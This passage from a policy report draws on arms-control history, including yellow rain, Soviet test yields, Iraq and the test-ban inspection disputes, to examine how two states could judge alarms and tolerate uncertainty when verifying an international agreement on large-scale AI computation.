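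Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that worked on detecting nuclear tests, as a precedent for joint testing. Its scientists started work before governments had agreed on a test-ban treaty, and spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that later became part of the treaty's verification system. But the group worked within established arms control institutions, and Daley thinks an AI counterpart could not take that long. He suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The tests would measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

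Few people work on AI verification who could run red-team tests. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a two-day workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed small demonstrations of network taps and secure clusters for checking records. The participants thought that demonstrations built from off-the-shelf parts could be fairly representative of treaty equipment. They also found that mainland China had essentially no research community working on AI verification for treaties, so a panel that both governments trust would first need Chinese experts to join it.

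## Judging an alarm in the light of past errors

State B can estimate from red-team trials how often its system errs. When an alarm comes outside a trial, State B still has to decide whether it is false. Governments have faced the same decision about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They have sometimes accused states on bad evidence and sometimes overlooked large secret programmes.

### Accusations that failed

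In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described aircraft spraying their villages with a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and had handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported that samples contained trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce.

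*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how later findings undermined this evidence. A British government scientist noticed in January 1982 that the yellow material was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had added the pollen to keep the toxins in people's lungs. But no two spots contained the same mixture of pollen, and the grains in one sample were hollow shells, like those that honeybees excrete. In March 1984 Meselson and two bee experts in Thailand saw wild bees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more.

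The toxin findings were no more reliable. The Minnesota laboratory had previously handled large amounts of the same toxins, which could have contaminated its samples. The US Army's laboratory found no toxins in 251 environmental samples, and Britain's found none in about 70. A 1987 internal American report listed the toxins in 24 of 146 people whom investigators had identified as unexposed controls.

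The interviews had presupposed that attacks took place. An early Army questionnaire began by asking about the refugee's health before "this incident", and interpreters brought in only people who said they had witnessed an attack. From 1983 a more careful American team questioned some of the refugees again. One man who had claimed to see six deaths "with his own eyes" told them he had only heard about the attacks from others. After two years the team reported that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion, but the government did not publish the finding. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the government was still repeating the charge to Congress in 1987.

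Meselson was a leading critic of the charge, so his account is not neutral. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, leaves open the possibility that an unidentified chemical harmed the refugees, but he agrees that the investigation was badly flawed, partly because nobody had recorded who handled the samples on their way to the laboratory. If there was an attack, these flaws deprived the investigators of their best chance of proving it.

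The dispute over **Soviet nuclear tests** turned on a single correction. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts worked out an explosion's yield $q$ from its seismic magnitude $M$, using

$$M = A + B\log q + \text{bias correction}.$$

They had derived $A$ and $B$ from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock absorbs much of the seismic energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site transmits it better, so an equal explosion there looks larger. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when its Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

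Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that in 1977 an Air Force review panel agreed that estimates of Soviet test yields needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. If the Soviet site had distorted estimates as much as the Alaskan one, a legal 150-kiloton test would still have looked like 290 kilotons after half the correction in magnitude. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly alleged "likely" violations.

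Officials also misread the random error. Their method was accurate to within a factor of two, and they told Congress that a test measuring 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. If the errors were independent, the chance that two such tests would both look legal was less than 1 in 1,600. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt when he told Congress that the government could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

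Supporters of the accusation objected to the correction itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* criticized President Carter's administration for using it to turn apparent violations into compliance. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and that the same methods put about as many American tests above it. If a state tests exactly at the limit, about half its tests will measure slightly above it. Also in 1988, the on-site instrument that Washington preferred measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, and the State Department declared the test legal.

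The government stopped alleging "likely" violations in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute delayed a complete ban on testing. They also say the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed such a ban for other reasons, so the accusation may have been more an excuse for the delay than its cause.

By then seismologists could correct a mistake much faster. On 16 August 1997 they recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a year earlier. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site, and early analysis put the tremor nearby, so officials suspected a secret test. Using data from more stations, seismologists placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. In November the CIA announced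 that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear.

Researchers outside government helped correct the error because they had their own seismic data. But President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate in September, while the suspicion remained, and opponents could use the confusion to argue that nobody could verify a ban. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 for several reasons, and it is unclear how much this episode mattered.

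The error over **Iraq** did far more harm. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most of them thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, although specialists at the Department of Energy considered the tubes better suited to rockets. The agencies also believed a defector, code-named Curveball, who had told German intelligence about mobile biological laboratories that he later admitted inventing.

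United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding an active weapons programme. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and the war killed more than 100,000 Iraqis. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, so they took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful hiding.

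### Programmes that governments overlooked

Analysts had some reason for that assumption, because they had underestimated Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors regularly accounted for Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and at a new plant at Tarmiya. Iraq used large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War as too inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. Satellites had photographed Tarmiya, but the plant had no security fence of its own and its power cables were buried. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the war, with help from a defector.

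Syria disguised a nuclear reactor in a similar way. American intelligence knew that Syrian and North Korean nuclear officials were in contact, and had seen a large building under construction near the Euphrates. Analysts found the building puzzling but did not identify it as a reactor. Syria had hidden its distinctive shape behind extra walls and a false roof, and pumped water from the river instead of building a cooling tower. Israel supplied photographs from inside the building in 2007 and bombed it in September of that year. The IAEA, which first received the American evidence in April 2008, concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

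The United States suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons without providing for inspections, but greatly underestimated the scale of the Soviet program. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the team that showed the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

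Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and from later defectors. According to Tucker, part of the work took place under the cover of Biopreparat, a large pharmaceutical organisation. The discredited yellow rain charge probably made correct American suspicions easier to dismiss. State B should also not rely on one trusted expert, since Meselson was largely right about yellow rain but at first wrong about Sverdlovsk.

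### Alarms that proved right

In May 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and had laboratories analyse the dust. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then reveals the plutonium's age. After $t$ years,

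$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}} \approx 2^{t/14}-1.$$

The samples pointed to North Korea having separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. By 1992, plutonium from those years should have shown ratios of about 16%, 10% and 5%.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, but they never established how much plutonium the country had. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

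The other success required no inspectors on the ground. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, but this one stood hundreds of kilometres inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty permitted, but its position and direction fitted early warning much better. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation. Settling the matter took six years, even though the negotiators had written a rule about features that satellites could see.

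| Cause of the error or success | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators asked leading questions and relied on unconfirmed laboratory results | Yellow rain | Accusation failed |
| Analysts corrected only part of a known measurement bias | Soviet nuclear tests | Accusation failed |
| Analysts linked a poorly located tremor to unrelated activity | Novaya Zemlya, 1997 | Accusation failed |
| Analysts trusted weak sources and read missing evidence as concealment | Iraq, 2002–2003 | Accusation failed |
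| Inspectors checked only declared material, and analysts were not expecting an old method | Iraq before 1991 | Missed programme |
| Analysts saw the building but not its disguised purpose | Syria's reactor | Missed programme |
| Nobody had the right to inspect, and civilian work provided cover | Soviet biological weapons | Missed programme, at least in scale |
| Physical samples contradicted a precise declaration | North Korea, 1992 | Correct alarm |
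| Satellites could see the features that the rule restricted | Krasnoyarsk radar | Correct alarm |

State B can't calculate error rates from this table. Four of the six accusations failed, but these cases are well known because they led to a war, a scandal or a long dispute. The table leaves out the many anomalies that inspectors resolved quietly, the compliant states that nobody accused, and undiscovered violations. The number of accusations also depends on how one counts, since American reports on yellow rain listed about 400 separate attacks. The table is more useful as a list of mistakes that State B should look for in its own reasoning.

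### From an anomaly to a response

State B and State A should agree on a procedure before the first alarm, because afterwards each will favour the rules that help its own case. The cases above suggest six steps.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Both states copy the relevant records and seal the equipment before anyone discusses what went wrong. In Moscow, officials destroyed laboratory data while anti-doping investigators were still negotiating access to it. The states should also record everyone who handles the evidence.

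2. **Repeat the measurement.** A second laboratory or machine, with no part in the first result, tests the same material along with control samples. Tucker points to what can happen without this step. In August 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after finding a chemical linked to nerve gas in a single soil sample. No laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result.

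3. **Ask for clarification.** A guilty state may lie, as the Soviet Union did about Sverdlovsk and Krasnoyarsk. Its answer is still useful if it is specific enough to test. Contaminated meat, for example, would not infect people along a line downwind of a laboratory.

4. **Widen access.** Inspectors examine nearby records, sites or staff that they would normally leave alone. They should write down beforehand which findings would support an innocent explanation, so that they cannot treat every result as suspicious.

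5. **Adjudicate.** Technical experts first report what happened and how sure they are. Governments then decide whether it broke the agreement and how much it matters. *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* similarly combines technical findings about yields with policy judgements about what a violation would mean.

6. **Respond.** The response can range from closing the case to ending the agreement. Roberts (2001) describes political, economic and military tools for dealing with violations, and looks to the great powers on the UN Security Council to use them.

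How much proof State B needs depends on how it plans to respond. Tucker suggests that a *preponderance of evidence*, the standard in civil lawsuits, may be enough to express concern or request an inspection, but that sanctions should require something closer to the standard in criminal trials. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended the yellow rain accusation by arguing that waiting for certainty could have led to thousands of deaths. Tucker accepts that governments may have to act on incomplete evidence, but not when their own careless work left it incomplete.

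A preponderance standard may still be hard to apply because, by Bayes' rule, allies who start with different suspicions will draw different conclusions from the same alarm. The technical report should therefore state how likely the evidence would be if State A had cheated and how likely if it had complied. Each government can then combine these figures with its own prior probability that State A cheated.

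### How existing treaties divide the steps

| Step | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the anomaly | IAEA inspectors and analysts | Inspectors on routine visits, or a member state | A global sensor network collects data, and member states interpret them |
| Ask for clarification | The IAEA asks the state | A state must answer another's request within 10 days | A state must answer another's request within 48 hours |
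| Widen access | *Special inspection*: the IAEA asks for access, and its Board can demand it if the state refuses | *Challenge inspection*: goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours | *On-site inspection*: goes ahead only if 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council approve |
| Judge compliance | The Board of Governors | The Executive Council and the conference of member states | The Executive Council and the conference of member states |
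| Respond | The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council | Members can restrict the state's rights, recommend sanctions or go to the UN | Members can restrict the state's rights, recommend sanctions or go to the UN |

The voting rules affect how easily a suspected state can block an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected state needs the votes of 31 of the 41 council members to stop a challenge inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, it only has to keep 22 of the 51 council members from voting yes.

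Yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that asks for one has to accuse another state openly, may have to reveal its intelligence, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The IAEA can request a special inspection without an accusation from a state, but it has very rarely done so, and North Korea showed that a state can refuse.

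*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) observes that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. It proposes that unusual patterns of computation should trigger an AI inspection automatically. State B could then get more information without making an accusation. But if every false alarm sent inspectors into State A's data centres, State A would soon want to leave the agreement. The states could make the first three steps automatic and require a decision for the rest.

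Automatic triggers also don't ensure the final step, action against State A. If State A were the United States or China, it could veto any Security Council action against it, so State B and its allies would have to prepare their own response.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 95% of the bilateral inspection arrangements in their database relied on the two states' own inspectors. A separate organisation's findings would be harder to dismiss as political. State A and State B could get part of that benefit from a permanent joint commission with a few experts from other countries.

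### A failed hash check at State A

Suppose State B picks one of State A's records at random. State A brings the file to the data centre that both states oversee, and the file's hash does not match the earlier commitment. State A may have altered the file, but it may also have brought the wrong version or stored the right one on a faulty disk. The monitor may have made a mistake when it first calculated the hash. State B might even have planted the error to gain access to State A's secrets.

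State B cannot tell from a mismatch how much of the record changed, because one wrong bit changes the hash as completely as a new file does. But State A can clear up an innocent mismatch if it kept a backup. If the backup matches the commitment, State B has the original record and can re-execute it.

The states can make other innocent causes easier to prove by hashing each file in small pieces. If a one-megabyte piece fails the check, a computer can flip each of its 8 million bits in turn. If one of these flips restores the committed hash, a single bit had changed and the file is otherwise intact. A state that had rewritten part of the record could not pass this test. State A should also check each hash when the monitor first produces it, and lose the right to blame the monitor if it does not object then.

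A different problem arises when the hash matches but re-execution gives a different answer. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found roughly one to 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, State A's 100,000 chips would suffer about one to 26 errors a year. If State B re-executed a thousandth of the work, it would come across an error at most once every 40 years or so. State A therefore could not attribute several failures in one month to random errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays. A defective chip could err much more often, but State B could test the chip to see whether it caused the failures.

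The illustrative standard for State A allows one month for a response at declared sites, including the time to confirm an alarm. The states might divide it like this:

| By day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserve | Both states copy the file and the commitment, and guards seal the disk and the machine that hashed the file |
| 2 | Repeat | Machines that each state and a third party trust hash the file and its backup again |
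| 4 | Clarify | State A explains the mismatch in writing and supplies its maintenance records |
| 14 | Widen access | State B has another 600 random records from the site checked, and interviews the staff who handled the file |
| 21 | Adjudicate | The joint commission reports its findings |
| 30 | Respond | State B closes the case, imposes a penalty or leaves the agreement |

If all 600 extra records pass, and the check always detects a false record, State B can be 95% confident that less than 0.5% of the site's recorded work is false. If the site held all 100,000 chips, 0.5% would be the work of about 500 chips, the most State B can tolerate. The original mismatch might remain unexplained, but it would be very unlikely to be part of a large falsification of the records. State B would still need other checks to detect unrecorded work.

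To increase the pressure, Baker and colleagues suggest that State B could start with requests for clarification and more intensive checks of the suspicious area. The extra work would also encourage State A to keep careful records. If doubts remain, the machines could release more detailed results, or people could read the confidential records. State A's own employees would read them first. State B's inspectors would read them only as a last resort, since that would expose State A's secrets.

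In an extreme case, State B could demand that State A switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, pausing all 100,000 would cost $4.8 million a day. A full pause would stop any violation on the declared chips, giving State B more time to reach a careful verdict. But State B could use a pause to hold back a competitor. The states could require State B to pay the cost if the alarm proves false.

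### Telling fault from malice

Cankaya calls this the *attribution problem*. A failed hash does not show whether a machine error or cheating caused it. He cites the mistaken confidence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. He wants the states to agree on increasing levels of disclosure that reliably end in a finding of either technical error or malice, but he has not worked out the steps and asks other experts to suggest them.

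The historical cases suggest that a procedure can't always determine whether a mismatch is an honest fault or a violation. Investigators still disagree about parts of the yellow rain affair, and the IAEA never learned how much plutonium North Korea had separated by 1992. The joint commission should therefore be able to report that a mismatch remains unresolved. If it had to choose, it might call an honest fault malicious or excuse a real violation.

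Unresolved cases can become informative as they accumulate. Suppose tests show that honest work leaves an average of one unexplained failure a year, and that these failures are independent. An honest State A would then have about a 2% chance of four or more in a year. State B could agree in advance to treat a fourth failure within a year as grounds for a wider investigation. It should also look at where and when the failures occur. Faulty disks should damage records of all kinds, while a cheat's failures may cluster in records of large workloads or appear after State B has asked for a particular file.

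A patient cheat could keep its failures below the agreed number. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest that State B impose part of a penalty for an ambiguous violation, or impose the full penalty with some probability. Because false punishment weakens deterrence, a temporary increase in checks would be a safer first penalty. It places little burden on an honest state and makes a cheat more likely to be caught.

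The procedure works less well for hidden chips. If State B suspects a secret data centre, the two states may have no shared file or device to examine. State B's evidence may come from a spy whom it can't name, and State A can refuse access by saying that the building is a military base. The joint commission could propose a visit limited to looking for large computing equipment and its power supply. If State A refused that too, State B would have to choose a response without knowing what was in the building.

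## Deciding how much uncertainty an agreement can bear

State B will probably never settle every doubt about State A, so it has to decide before signing how much doubt it can accept. If it accepts too little, it may end up with no agreement. Critics of strict verification say governments have made this mistake repeatedly. Their best-known example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban.

### Three inspections or seven

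By the early 1960s seismometers could detect most underground explosions, but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year. He wrote to President Kennedy that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had called two to four enough, but Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Early in 1963 the United States lowered its request to seven, and Khrushchev stayed at three. Each figure was a government's judgement about how much doubt it could accept and, as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist.

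Seven visits were still much better than three at catching a series of tests, though neither number was likely to catch a single test. Suppose that seismologists could not explain 50 tremors a year, that inspectors picked among them at random, and that they always recognised a test site. If one tremor was a secret test, three visits would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 50% and 81%.

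The Soviet Union would allow only three unmanned seismic stations on its territory, and the United States wanted more. The two governments also had not agreed how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams or how the teams would travel. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where sceptics already thought seven visits too few.

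In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others from outside. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, but it did not cover underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out more than 1,000 more of them. The disagreement over four inspections was not the only reason, since Kennedy might have lost the Senate vote on any comprehensive ban. But holding out for seven inspections helped leave Soviet underground tests legal, so it gave Washington no more assurance that they had stopped.

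### Missiles, biology and muffled explosions

In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States could easily demand inspections "anywhere, anytime" while Soviet leaders refused any on-site inspection. Once Mikhail Gorbachev's government began to accept on-site inspection, American intelligence agencies and weapons makers had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors at their own facilities. In August 1987 the United States withdrew the demand and asked for short-notice visits to listed sites. The final treaty allowed 20 of these visits a year at first, falling to ten.

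The narrower right did not cover undeclared sites, but the broader one might not have helped much, because inspectors would still have needed to know where to look. Searching the whole Soviet Union would not have turned up the 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles, because they were in Eastern Europe.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add some. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept some randomly chosen visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American ambassador Donald Mahley rejected the draft. He said it would not improve his government's ability to verify compliance and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk.

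Both objections can be true at once of a technology that civilians use everywhere. A visitor to a vaccine plant may learn a valuable industrial process and still be unable to tell whether the plant made a weapon last month. Supporters of the protocol wanted to make it harder for a state to use an open factory as cover, which is a more modest aim than proof. Daley warns against blaming verification alone for the failure, because the delegations also fought over export controls. No stronger inspection system took the protocol's place, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

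The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. The treaty needed 67 votes to pass. Some senators doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without testing, and others doubted that anyone could detect cheating. Days before the vote, newspapers reported that the CIA could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to confirm compliance.

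Much of the technical argument concerned *cavity decoupling*, in which a state muffles a bomb by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. In an American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, this weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold, so a one-kiloton explosion would look like a 14-ton one. But to muffle five kilotons fully in salt, a state needs a cavity about 85 metres across. It also has to dig the cavity unobserved, keep radioactive gas from leaking out and guess the yield of a design it has not yet tested.

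A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2002 that nobody could confidently hide an underground nuclear test larger than one or two kilotons if the treaty's sensor network was fully working. A second committee reported in 2012 that monitoring had improved. It calculated that across most of the northern continents, a cheating state that wanted no more than a 10% risk of detection would have to keep its test below one kiloton, even if the explosion was fully muffled.

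These findings narrowed the dispute but did not rule out very small tests, and supporters and opponents of the treaty disagree about what Russia or China could gain from such tests. In February 2026 the US government accused China of having used decoupling to conceal a test in June 2020. China rejected the charge, and the organisation that runs the sensor network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time. Nobody can demand an on-site inspection because the treaty is not in force. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and for years after the Senate vote it continued to refrain from testing without gaining the right to inspect anyone else.

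### Who decides what is adequate

Nancy Gallagher's history *The Politics of Verification* (1999) offers an explanation for these disputes, which Daley applies to AI. Instruments have detection limits, evasion takes resources and false alarms have measurable rates, so scientists can rule out some claims about what a verification system would catch. But science can't determine how much of the remaining risk a country should take. Politicians decide that, and their bargaining determines what counts as adequate verification.

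On this view, people who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also use uncertainty against it. Opponents of a test ban could assume ideal rock, perfect construction and no leaks, then treat any remaining chance of a hidden test as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters could dwell on how hard it would be to hide a test. Both sides had real technical points. Daley expects the same dispute over limits on computation, where some objections will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements" and others will expose real defects.

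American governments described their standards as "adequate" or "effective", words that left plenty of room for such bargaining. But Gallagher's thesis does not mean that any standard will do. The inspectors who accepted 97% of the fakes in the 1967 weapons test would have been inadequate under any political settlement that depended on them.

### When one missed violation is too many

Defenders of strict standards can point to agreements that failed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a vast secret weapons programme in violation of it. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked well during inspections, but these ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a cruise missile that the treaty banned, but Russia denied the accusation.

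American intelligence found that missile without inspectors, but finding it did not restore compliance. Washington made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, with the missiles still in service. The strategist Fred Iklé had warned in his essay *After Detection—What?* (1961) that a democracy might hesitate to respond even to a violation it could prove, because a response costs money and carries risks. If so, a government should want both a good chance of detection and violations that are rare and small enough that a slow response still works.

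Cheating is also harder for open countries than for closed ones. A free press, lawsuits and talkative employees make it hard for some governments to cheat at all. A rival with fewer leaks could have much more room to break the same formal rules.

With AI, a state might gain more by cheating than in any of these cases. A few dozen hidden missiles would not have overturned the balance of power in 1987, but a single undetected training run could overturn it if the first state to train a sufficiently capable model gained a lasting advantage. State B would also have held back its own research while State A went ahead, so it might be worse off than if it had never signed.

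A simple comparison shows what this argument needs. Let $q$ be the probability that State A cheats and $\varepsilon$ the probability that State B misses the violation until it is too late. Let $L_1$ be State B's loss in that case. Without an agreement both states race, State A wins with probability $w$, and State B then loses $L_0$. Racing also causes an expected harm $C$, for instance through accidents with hastily tested models. Leaving aside what State B would gain by winning, it does better to sign when

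$$q\,\varepsilon\,L_1 < w\,L_0 + C.$$

Suppose that $q$ is 30% and, to begin with, that racing does no harm in itself. The table gives the detection probability State B would need. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the inputs.

| State A's chance of winning an open race | Needed if a missed violation is as bad as losing the race | Needed if it is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
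| 5% | 83% | 92% |

A State B that is far ahead therefore needs much better verification than one that fears losing, even if both face the same cheat and use the same instruments. It needs even better verification if it also expects large gains from winning. Harm from racing lowers the requirement. In the second row, if $C$ is a tenth of $L_0$, the needed detection probability falls from 83% to 50% in the milder case. So two experts can agree on every error rate in a system and still reasonably disagree about whether to sign.

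Daley accepts the core of the objection. He discusses an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, with no cap on their size, and thinks it plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could become decisive, the state that is behind would welcome the notice, but the leader would have no reason to give it, and better sensors can't change that.

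### "We don't have trust and we can't verify"

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, made the argument on Fox News in September 2026, shortly before a summit in Washington. He said it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured any AI commitments, unlike in the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He added that China had already rejected a slowdown, and warned against handing it "the whole ball game".

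Sacks was right that no working system could verify a broad AI treaty that month. But "any" covers very different promises, and a promise to declare large data centres is far easier to check than a promise to stop secret research on a few chips. The comparison with the Cold War also overstates how well treaties could be verified then. Ronald Reagan made "trust, but verify" famous with a missile treaty whose negotiators conceded that they could not rule out hidden missiles.

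Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued days earlier that pacing AI development globally "will require cooperation with China", while calling for the United States to keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering" and confrontation. The Associated Press also reported that an account linked to Chinese state media called on the United States to show first that safety rules worked on its own companies. This is also a demand for verification, and to meet it, American officials would have to decide what evidence they could safely give.

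Beijing also has reasons for suspicion. Four people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation brushed aside American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". A demand from Washington for strict inspections could confirm that impression, even if it were sincere.

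Domestic politics is also part of the cycle that Daley expects between fear of spying and doubt about compliance. Officials and legislators who must approve the agreement cite the doubt and raise the standard of verification. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each had only a 40% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, the six together would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

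The 95% would also fall to 76% if there were a 20% chance that State A had found a way around all six approaches. And State B cannot attach a monitor to a chip it does not know about, so against a hidden site it might have only the three approaches that rely on people, which at 40% each would give 78%. Layering checks is a good answer to the claim that every check has flaws, but a weaker answer to Sacks if his real worry is hidden chips, or if he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to need better odds than these.

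### What the two governments discussed

China and the United States have begun to talk, though about easier matters. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they held the first round in September, during trade consultations in the United States. After the summit that followed, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

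Expectations for the November talks were modest. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the same state-linked account that had challenged the United States over its own companies, listed three likely topics, none of which was verification: how to grade AI risks, how to report incidents, and how to involve more countries. The post did say that failing to report an incident should have consequences. That would still require verification, because someone would have to discover incidents that a government had kept quiet.

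Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The main reported result was the unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

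The governments had scheduled the second round of the separate AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group. It is unclear whether that round took place. No announced agenda or reported result from either meeting mentions verification.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He told a panel that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. In the comparison above, Washington may think $w$ is low and Beijing may think it is high, so even before discussing any devices, they would disagree about how good verification has to be.

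### A test for any demand

When someone insists on a further check, State B can ask which violation it would catch, what secrets it would expose, and what would happen if the demand ended the talks. Supporters and opponents of an agreement both have to answer the last question, because supporters may exaggerate the dangers of a race and opponents may compare an imperfect treaty with a perfect one that nobody has offered.

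| Demand | What it would catch | Cost in secrets | What happens without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven test-ban visits a year, not three | A series of small tests more often; a single test rarely | Four more visits a year to closed regions | Underground testing stays legal |
| Missile inspections anywhere, at any time | Hidden missiles, if inspectors know where to look | Soviet inspectors at American bases and factories | The missiles stay in place |
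| Biological inspections that can prove compliance | Secret weapons work in civilian plants | Industrial processes and biodefence research | No inspections at all |
| Detection of muffled tests below one kiloton | Small tests of disputed value | More sensors and visits near test sites | No right to on-site inspection |

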